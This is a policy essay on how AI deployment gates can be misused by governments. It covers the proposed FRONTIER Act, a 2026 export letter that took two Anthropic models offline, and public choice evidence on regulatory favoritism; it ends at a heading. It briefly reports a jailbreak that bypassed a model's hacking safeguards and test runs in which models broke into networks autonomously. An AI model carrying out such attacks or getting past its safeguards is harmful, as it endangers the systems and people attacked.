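# Designing AI deployment gates that resist pretextual use by governments

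## What a deployment gate is and how a government can misuse one

A deployment gate is a legal rule or power under which a government can delay, restrict or block the release of an AI model because of what the model can do. Other industries have had gates for decades. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes these agencies as models for AI. It describes gates on training a model, on releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy), and on giving customers access through an API (an online connection to a model that stays on the developer's own machines).

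A gate is meant to catch dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale. But a ministry that can keep a company's main product off the market by citing safety can also do so when its real motive is something else. Lawyers call the stated reason in such a case a pretext. The likely victim is a disfavored firm, one that officials want to punish or weaken for reasons unrelated to the danger of its product.

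Gates differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under an approval rule, the model stays off the market until officials approve it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version called "release gate regulation", in which regulators authorize a risky model based on independent tests and can otherwise ask for more tests, safeguards or training. Under a stop power, the company can release the model unless officials act to halt it. An official can therefore misuse an approval rule to hurt a company simply by not acting on its application.

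One kind of gate can also turn into the other. China's rules for public chatbots started as a light requirement to register and undergo a security assessment, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Regulators then began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well as safety.

### The parts of a gate

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a useful example because it specifies every part a gate needs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It has not become law, and LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* listed it as still before a House committee in September. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model in an emergency.

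Two conditions must hold before the power can be used. The developer must have trained the model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk has a fairly tight definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come by one of three routes: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. "Imminent" is looser. It covers any risk that is "present or impending", and much of the argument in a real dispute would probably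 be about whether the risk fits that description.

The next step is the test, in which somebody runs the model and measures what it does. If relevant methods have been published, the Secretary must apply them and attach the resulting technical assessment to the finding. Otherwise, the Secretary needs a written factual basis but no test. The first dispute may therefore be decided without a test unless the Secretary has published methods by then.

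The Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, makes the decision. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can act over that official's objection. The order must name the developer and the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, set out the restrictions and state what would end them. An official who has put the conditions for release in writing will find it awkward to add an unrelated one later.

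The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger, but it lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Review also has two stages. The developer can ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and justify the order. After that, a federal court in Washington can set a final order aside. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, and justify any redactions. Provisional orders go to congressional committees within three days, but the Secretary does not have to publish them.

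A much thinner arrangement already exists in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It has a trigger (the label "covered frontier model"), a classified test, and a decision-maker (the director of the National Security Agency). Developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump expressly ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, so it contains no power to block a release, and therefore no time limit on a block, no review of one, and no published reasons.

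That can become harmful if officials find another power to use. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's models, and none of those protections applied. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible on its face but called the result "a standardless export letter".

### Why governments want one

Models that can break into computers make the clearest case for a deployment gate. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the British government's tests of OpenAI models on the hardest simulated network its testers had built. Two models broke in without human help on every completed run, by routes the testers had not planted, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and only about $50 of computing,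 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favored the attacker, because the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

A delay gives defenders time. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that the big technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If those companies get a strong model some weeks before attackers do, they can patch first. Timing matters even more when a developer publishes a model's weights. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can withdraw the model after that, and argues for a power to pause it before release.

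This case is weakest on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible. Three weeks after that warning, Horne's agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, and holding back one American company's newest release would have done little about either. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, concludes that governments should fix the insecure systems instead, since capable foreign models will be easy to download. That conclusion seems too hasty when a new model is far ahead of the open ones. Marginal risk also matters for preventing misuse, because an official who is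 free to ignore it can find a danger in any strong model, including one they already wanted to find dangerous.

### Four kinds of misuse

Supporters and opponents of deployment gates agree about the risk of government misuse more than they agree on most things. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting but concedes that administrations "could weaponize their authority over AI releases for reasons other than safety". Castro, who opposes a gate, thinks technical decisions "inevitably become political ones" once a company needs permission. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI counterpart of the Food and Drug Administration to punish politically disfavored companies. None of them says much about how the abuse would work in practice, and the methods differ considerably. Suppose a country has a ministry that runs a gate, two AI companies called Alder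 and Birch, and a minister who strongly dislikes Alder.

The crudest way to misuse a gate is to invent a danger. The minister blocks Alder's new model, claiming it can design nerve agents. The ministry's own chemists have tested it and found it no more helpful than a library, and the "confidential assessment" cited in the order does not exist.

The ministry can also enforce a real rule against only one company, which is selective application. Alder's model breaks into seven of the ministry's ten test networks, where the limit is five, and the minister blocks it. Everything in the order against Alder is accurate, but Birch's model also breaks into seven and has been on sale since spring.

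A government can also use a gate as leverage when the danger is real. In this case, Alder's model is over the limit, and the ministry rightly holds it back. An official then mentions over lunch that the review might go faster if Alder dropped its lawsuit over a police contract. Alder drops the suit, and a week later the ministry lifts the order, although the model hasn't changed. Castro describes a related method that needs no gate, in which the government writes its demands into the contracts it has with most large AI companies.

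The fourth method is to approve a friend's model regardless of its test results. Birch's next model breaks into nine networks in the test. Its founder is a generous donor, so the ministry decides that the test needs "further validation" and clears the model in the meantime. Because there is no order, a court has very little to review, and the people at risk do not know they are at risk. Favoritism also makes honest clearances less trustworthy. Sexton observes that vetting is useful to the public only if a cleared model has been judged safe on the evidence, and a clearance that depends on the developer's standing with the White House "offers no such assurance".

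Selective application and leverage are the hardest of these abuses to catch because the stated reason is true. If a ministry invents a danger, an outsider can rerun the test and get a different result, but rerunning the test in Alder's case would again find seven networks. The evidence of abuse is instead in what the ministry did about Birch or in what somebody said over lunch.

Much of this may also have an innocent explanation. A ministry with six testers has to test some company first. Birch may have better safeguards around an equally capable model, or the ministry may have had a tip about Alder and none about Birch. Regulators also bargain routinely, and "we will let you release this if you add monitoring" is a legitimate bargain, but outsiders can't easily tell it from an improper one. After the June 2026 letter, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted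 that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight and found it "hard to tell" whether safety or dislike of Anthropic had driven the decision.

Choosing a remedy is also difficult. Cancelling the order benefits everyone if the danger was invented, but if the danger was real, cancelling it puts a dangerous model on the market for the sake of fairness. The judge would rather extend the restriction to Birch, or keep the restriction and remove the favor, but a court reviewing a single order against a single company is badly placed to do either.

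### The legal terms

When a company challenges an agency's decision in an American court, the judges normally rely on the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. They can often detect an invented danger from the record because the test results are missing or contradict the agency's claim. But the lunch is unlikely to appear in the record, and there will be no results for Birch if the ministry deliberately avoided testing it.

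Judges then usually ask whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this modest standard, they check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation that fits it, not whether they would have made the same choice. An agency can fail if it treats similar cases differently without explaining why, so Alder has an argument if it can show that Birch's case is similar. The FRONTIER Act would have the court apply this standard to final orders.

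Deference is a court's practice of accepting an official judgment without deciding the question afresh. Mark and Scher explain that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute and instead decide its meaning themselves. They still defer heavily to officials on facts and predictions, especially when the officials invoke national security. Whether a model is too dangerous to release is largely a prediction, and very often one about national security.

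The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear, and it can shift within one scheme. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary carries it at the department's hearing, but in court the company has to show that the order was unlawful. In an approval scheme, the company normally has to demonstrate safety. But Mark and Scher point out that if American courts come to treat the release of a model as a form of speech, a licensing scheme may need four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether software is speech.

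Finally, a false reason is different from a mixed motive. A reason is false if the danger does not exist or the official never believed in it. A motive is mixed when the danger is real and the official knows it, but also wants to hurt the company. The usual test for a mixed motive is to ask what the official would have done without the wish to hurt the company. If the minister would have blocked any company whose model broke into seven networks, the grudge against Alder did not affect the decision. If a friendlier company would have got a phone call and a month to fix the problem, the grudge decided the case, even though the order contains no false statement.

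The FRONTIER Act's procedure would be the only lawful route for any federal action that limits a developer's work on a frontier model and that officials take "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The quoted wording is evidently meant to cover actions taken on several grounds at once, so an official could not avoid the hearing and the deadlines by adding a second reason about trade or procurement. An official who gave only the second reason and kept quiet about the risk might avoid them.

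## How the United States restricted AI models in 2026 without a licensing law

The United States had no law for licensing AI models at the start of summer 2026, and Congress had not passed one by December. During those months, the federal government got Anthropic to take two models off the market worldwide for 18 days with only a letter, and delayed an OpenAI model's general release by nearly two weeks with only a request.

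### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up its classified test and voluntary early-access scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that Trump left the central term, "covered frontier model", undefined, and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. By June 12, the threshold and the scheme were still weeks from completion.

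The disclaimer about licensing was also narrower than it sounded. In the Federal Register text, it covers only the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls what followed a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. It did go against the spirit of the order, but Anthropic could not have used the order to stop it, because another provision denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

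Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company had offered only to a limited group, but adds safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. A researcher at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way past those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

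The letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Serving Americans remained legal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that requests reach a model through other companies' software, coding tools and automated agents as well as personal logins, so a developer often can't tell who is using it. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 running. The shutdown affected every customer of the two models, and Reddie allows that it may also have served a political purpose for the company.

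The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the letter, citing the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic added automated filters that would block more cybersecurity work and temporarily send some ordinary coding to an older model. The company also promised the government pre-release access to models and information about jailbreaks. Fox Business found it unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded the department.

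On the day of the first easing, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Because the government never issued an order, it never had to name a law that allowed one.

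*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, treats the two episodes as proof that the June order had actually created an involuntary preapproval system. That overstates the order's role, since neither restriction legally depended on it, but developers had good reason to conclude that they needed government approval in practice.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know: which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, so these are not two independent voices.)

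### What export law allows

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Many of the controls are public lists of goods and technologies. The bureau can act more quickly with an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a named item. The requirement applies at once.

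The bureau has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before a public rule (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The Anthropic letter, by contrast, named no buyers and applied to every foreigner.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the department cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Agencies are supposed to identify those technologies together first, and it is unclear whether they had ever done so for Anthropic's models. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence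 services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks this concern had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for addressing it with a worldwide requirement that applies regardless of country or use.

A bigger problem is that there may have been no export. Anthropic's models stayed on its servers, and customers abroad only typed questions and got answers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote use. Rozenshtein observes that the House evidently thought existing law did not cover such use.

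The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. To reach them, the department needed the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests the letter against that rule. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees neither its weights nor its source code.

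The government has two decent replies. One is that access does leak the technology, through distillation, in which a rival laboratory sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The department can argue this because Anthropic itself has complained of distillation. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations do not count giving a foreigner a runnable program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

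Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that the model's answers might be controlled technology when they contain information necessary for building something like a cyberweapon. This looks like the stronger argument, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, whereas the department had restricted the models as a whole.

A court might have resolved this, but export law makes that difficult. Section 4821 exempts the department's actions under the act from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute companies use to challenge federal agencies. Companies therefore cannot bring the usual claim that a decision was arbitrary and capricious. They can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but judges usually accept the second argument only when an agency has plainly overstepped.

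Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued, among other things, that the letter exceeded the statute. The department withdrew the letter a week later, so a judge had little left to strike down and the department never had to assemble and defend its evidence.

### Was the security worry real?

Several points favor the administration. Rozenshtein presents Anthropic's account alongside the administration's, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the jailbreak could yield a working cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and sent the letter as a last resort after the company refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to invent a problem.

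Anthropic had also said publicly that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. In the same month, officials held back a model made by OpenAI, which had recently signed a contract to work on the Pentagon's classified systems. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they invented the whole concern to hurt Anthropic. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

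Other facts suggest selective treatment. According to Anthropic, the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) adds that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The Cato Institute complains that officials relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in court over its exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon work, publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the exclusion had been right.

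Staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief against the Pentagon in that litigation, made the accusation most directly. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued that the government had repeatedly singled out one company, while models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme. Eight days after their June 18 article, OpenAI's launch was restricted too, so their comparison is now mostly about methods, since OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a letter. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had first received a request and turned it down, that difference has an innocent explanation.

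The letter went further than its stated ground required. A control aimed at Chinese or Russian military intelligence should not have to lock out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. The mismatch is weaker evidence of pretext than it looks, because officials in a hurry on a Friday evening could easily have written too broad a letter without any grudge.

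Trump's behavior is also ambiguous. RUSI, a British defense think tank, reports in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that he declared the company no longer a national security threat after meeting technology executives at the G7 summit in mid-June. This looks like bargaining, because he changed his mind after a meeting rather than a test. Yet the restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place for almost two more weeks, until the company had added its new filters.

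Two pieces of evidence would do much to settle the matter. One is a test of the jailbreak on Fable 5 and the other models on sale that week, which would show whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything the others did not. The other is a dated record of what officials asked of Anthropic before they sent the letter, and what they later asked of OpenAI. Neither is public. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, but the department did not explain in it which military-intelligence uses it feared.

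Just Security proposed at the time that the department end the speculation by describing the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to face the same treatment. Another CEPA commentary, which considers the danger exaggerated, argues that officials should have released at least some of any intelligence they had. The known facts fit a mixed motive at least as well as they fit either side's version, but nobody outside the dispute can check which explanation is right.

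Anthropic supports a government power to block models in principle, but it objected to the way the government blocked its own. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that the tests found unacceptably risky, and he also wanted protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic has an interest in this position, since a company on bad terms with the administration gains more from fixed rules than its rivals do.

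Most critics also want a statute, including some who dislike regulation. The Cato Institute opposes an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration but thinks the informal system is worse, because it publishes no reasons and allows no appeal. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Rasser wants models evaluated through a standard process and remedies kept in proportion to the problem, so that officials don't have to use emergency export controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's whole approach "volatile".

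### Other powers that could do the same job

Even if Congress passes a law for blocking dangerous models, with tests, deadlines and a hearing, an official who finds the procedure slow or lacks the evidence it requires can turn to an older power. The main older powers differ widely in scope and in what a company can do in response.

| Power | What officials could do with it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
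| Export letter | Require a license before foreigners use a model, which can force a worldwide shutdown | Remote use may not be an export, but the usual court review is unavailable |
| Economic sanctions | Forbid dealings with foreign users | Congress has exempted "informational materials" |
| Procurement exclusion | Stop agencies, and sometimes contractors, from using a company's products | It mainly affects government business, and courts can review it |
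| Defense Production Act | Make a company put government orders first or report on its work | Congress designed it mainly to get things produced |
| Informal request | Ask a company to delay or narrow a release | The company can refuse, at some risk |

The Treasury Department already uses sanctions to forbid supplying some cloud services to Russia. But according to the Harvard essay, sanctions are an even shakier basis for restricting AI models than export law, because a model and its answers are arguably informational materials. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, is also poorly suited to keeping a product off the market. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs and safety tests.

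Courts have already split over procurement exclusions. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). In September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

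Informal requests are probably the hardest to control, because their force comes from the government's other powers. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut down Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress reads the Anthropic letter as an implicit threat to every later model. RUSI worries that companies end up negotiating alone, and that a company officials have just labeled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. It contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but under powers set out in a published law.

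Secret terms make the problem worse. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and leaving out the Democrats. There is no evidence that anybody has done this, but outsiders could not find out if the framework were unpublished.

Congress may also strengthen one of these substitutes by accident. If it enacted the Remote Access Security Act and changed nothing else, it would remove the best legal objection to the June letter.

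### The exclusive-means clause

The usual legal remedy for this kind of switching is an exclusive-means clause, which makes one statute the only way to impose a given kind of restriction. In the best-known American example, Congress in 1978 made specified surveillance laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration wiretapped outside those laws, arguing that Congress had permitted this by authorizing military force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress tightened the clause so that only a statute expressly authorizing surveillance would count as an exception.

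*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, seems to draw on this experience. It allows emergency restrictions only through its own procedure, and this rule binds every federal officer, including the president. The rule also covers actions that restrict a model only in effect. Courts may not read any other law as permitting such a restriction unless that law expressly refers to the section of the act that contains this rule. A restriction imposed another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could go straight to a federal court in Washington to have it set aside. That would be a large improvement on Anthropic's position in June, when it could not bring the most natural legal claim.

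The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as covering restrictions on "imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds", so officials can avoid it by citing other grounds. The June letter, for example, formally cited emerging technology and diversion to foreign military intelligence, and it made no finding of imminent catastrophe. To use the clause against such a letter, Anthropic would have to prove, over the government's denial, that officials had acted because they thought its model was catastrophically dangerous. Sacks's public remarks about a cyberweapon would have helped Anthropic prove this, but a more careful administration would not make such remarks.

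Officials could also claim a danger too small to meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe. An official who claimed only that a model would help criminals steal a few million dollars could still send an export letter with no hearing and no deadline, because the clause would not apply. The bill would then protect companies least when the argument for blocking a model is weakest.

The clause also wouldn't cover most government requests. A threat to punish a company unless it delays a launch arguably has the effect of "conditioning" the release, which the clause does cover. But the remedy is to make the restriction unenforceable, and nobody had to enforce anything against OpenAI. A developer that will need the government's goodwill for its next model is also unlikely to sue over a two-week delay.

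Congress could close some of these gaps by covering any federal action that limits a model's release because of what the model can do, however small the danger. But this would also cover legitimate export controls, such as blocking a plan to ship a model's weights to a sanctioned laboratory. To avoid this, Congress could keep is-informed letters for their normal use against named foreign buyers and forbid letters that cut off all foreigners at once.

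The Center for American Progress instead proposes attaching the same safeguards, including disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps an override by Congress, to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". An official would then gain much less by switching to a different legal power, and a company would not have to prove the official's real reason. Informal requests would remain a problem unless the law treated them as restrictions.

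A simpler, partial remedy for selective use of export law needs no new statute. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau could use a holding category for newly controlled items to publish a control on models above stated technical limits. Every developer of such models would then face the same rule and could see it in advance.

Congress has also considered a much narrower fix for one of these powers. By late July, the 2027 defense bill contained language that would forbid designating an American company as a supply-chain risk because it had declined contract terms. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no text that the two chambers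 have agreed on. Until they agree, the language binds nobody, and negotiators can drop it without a separate vote. Even if it survives, it forbids only one reason for the designation, and a department that wants to exclude a supplier can usually find another.

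## Why officials and rival firms bend safety rules

An official with legal ways to restrict an AI model still needs a motive to misuse them. In public choice theory, a branch of economics, that motive is ordinary self-interest. Economists in this tradition assume that politicians, regulators and companies pursue their own goals under whatever rules they face, as buyers and sellers do in a market. Even without corruption, a minister who wants to be re-elected or a company that wants fewer competitors can bend a safety rule while sincerely believing in safety.

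The most famous work on how this applies to regulation, Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), starts from the fact that the state has a power to coerce that even its most powerful citizens lack. Stigler wrote mostly about industries that get the state to use this power for their benefit. Fred McChesney, a law professor, wrote about officials who use it against companies, which is the more direct danger for a disfavored firm.

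### Selling relief from a threat

A politician can raise money by handing out favors or by threatening a company with a loss and accepting payment to leave it alone. Economists call the second practice rent extraction, where "rent" means profit above the normal competitive level. Californians call a bill that legislators introduce to raise money this way a "milker bill". A company should be as willing to pay to escape a $1 million tax as to receive a $1 million subsidy. McChesney published the theory in 1987, and *High Plains Drifters* (McChesney 1998) explains it for general readers.

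Officials sometimes have to carry out a threat, because companies won't pay if they think it is a bluff. McChesney quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who compared this to the Mafia occasionally burning down the building of someone who hasn't paid. The June letter to Anthropic may likewise have convinced other developers that such threats are real, whatever the Commerce Department's motive was.

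Officials gain less from threatening a company with an order if the company can challenge it in court. Sidak (1998), in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, a review of McChesney's book, argues that a company should discount a threat by the chance that a court will strike down the order. If *L* is the loss from an order that stands, *p* the probability that the order survives in court and *c* the cost of suing, the company should pay at most about *pL* + *c* to avoid it.

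For AI models, this formula leaves out the cost of waiting. Suppose a block costs Alder, the imaginary developer, $100 million a week in sales that it can never recover, and the judge takes ten weeks to rule. Alder loses $1 billion even if it is certain to win. A ruling within one week would cut the loss to $100 million, so a quick court may protect Alder better than a strict one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order that courts mostly can't review would cost Alder about $640 million, which still gives an official considerable leverage.

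Sidak predicts that successful companies in innovative industries will be the favorite targets, because officials can take the most from them. Roughly five companies build the leading AI models, and under a gate each would need the government's goodwill again for every new release. McChesney expects politicians to take little enough each time that their victims keep producing. An official could therefore ask AI developers for something small at each release, not necessarily money, such as dropping a lawsuit or making a concession on a military contract.

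Courts would rarely see this kind of pressure, since a company that gives in has no reason to sue. Sidak concludes that judges should presume that a company challenging an outright expropriation has refused to pay. That presumption is too strong for deployment gates, because a company with a dangerous model also has reason to sue.

McChesney also argues that, where government is already too powerful, the public may be better off if companies can buy their way out of harmful regulation. This argument doesn't work for gates either, because if the danger is real, a company that buys its way out puts a dangerous model on the market.

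The evidence for the theory was thin in the 1990s, and McChesney admitted he had no compelling evidence that officials extract money more often than they sell favors. His own test used drug companies' share prices, which fell while President Clinton was planning to regulate drug prices and didn't recover after the Democrats dropped the plan in September 1994 or after the Republicans won Congress that November. McChesney inferred that the companies had paid politicians to be left alone, but investors may have thought that price controls could come back.

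### Political donations and the China tariffs

Much better evidence comes from the tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods from July 2018, which eventually covered about $550 billion of imports a year. Importers could ask the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office was supposed to consider whether the tariff would harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. The office decided alone, without effective outside oversight.

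In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether political donations affected decisions on tariff exemptions. Applicants filed 52,747 requests, and the researchers could use 7,015 of them, all from publicly traded companies with complete data. The office approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. For each company, they measured how much its political action committee (a fund that passes donations from employees and others to candidates) gave in the 2016 election cycle, relative to the company's size. They chose donations from before the tariffs so that companies could not have given the money to win an exemption.

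They then estimated how the chance of approval varied with donations among companies of similar size, profitability and industry. A company that gave one standard deviation more to Republicans (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval, while one that gave one standard deviation more to Democrats had a 3.40 point lower chance. Each difference is about a quarter of the average approval rate of 14.6%. They estimate that the office would have approved 928 requests instead of 1,022 if companies had spent nothing on donations and lobbying. Judging by share prices, approval was worth about $51 million to the median company.

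The donation results held up when the economists left out Republican states, compared companies within the same state, or dropped the industries that give most to Republicans. Lobbying also seemed to help, by 2.15 points, but this effect was not statistically significant in the within-state comparisons.

The same test found no effect of donations on 14,671 requests for exemption from the steel and aluminum tariffs. The Commerce Department handled those requests, posted them for public objections and worked under an inspector general. These safeguards may not explain the result, because the department approved almost 89% of the requests and so had much less room to be selective. The two programs also differed in other ways.

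The study covers only one administration and leaves out private companies and super PACs, which can take unlimited donations. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the economists wrote that they were only then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions that the Biden administration processed. Their figures also conflict on one of the official criteria. They write that the office almost never approved products on a list tied to China's industrial strategy, yet by their own count 62% of approved requests were for such products, against 35% of rejected ones. The donation effect probably holds, because it also appears in a version of the analysis that ignores the list, but the claim that strategic importance to China mattered most looks much less reliable.

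Fotak and colleagues could detect the pattern only because they had thousands of decisions, and no single company could have used their results to prove that its refusal was political. With an approval rate of 14.6%, a researcher would need about 1,500 decisions in each group to detect a 3.4-point difference reliably. If five AI developers each submitted four models a year, collecting that many decisions would take about 150 years. A bias much larger than the tariff office's could be detected sooner.

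Officials could also aim a deployment gate more precisely than a tariff exemption. An order blocking a model names one company, whereas when the tariff office exempted a product, every company importing it benefited, including the applicant's competitors.

### Companies that want the rule

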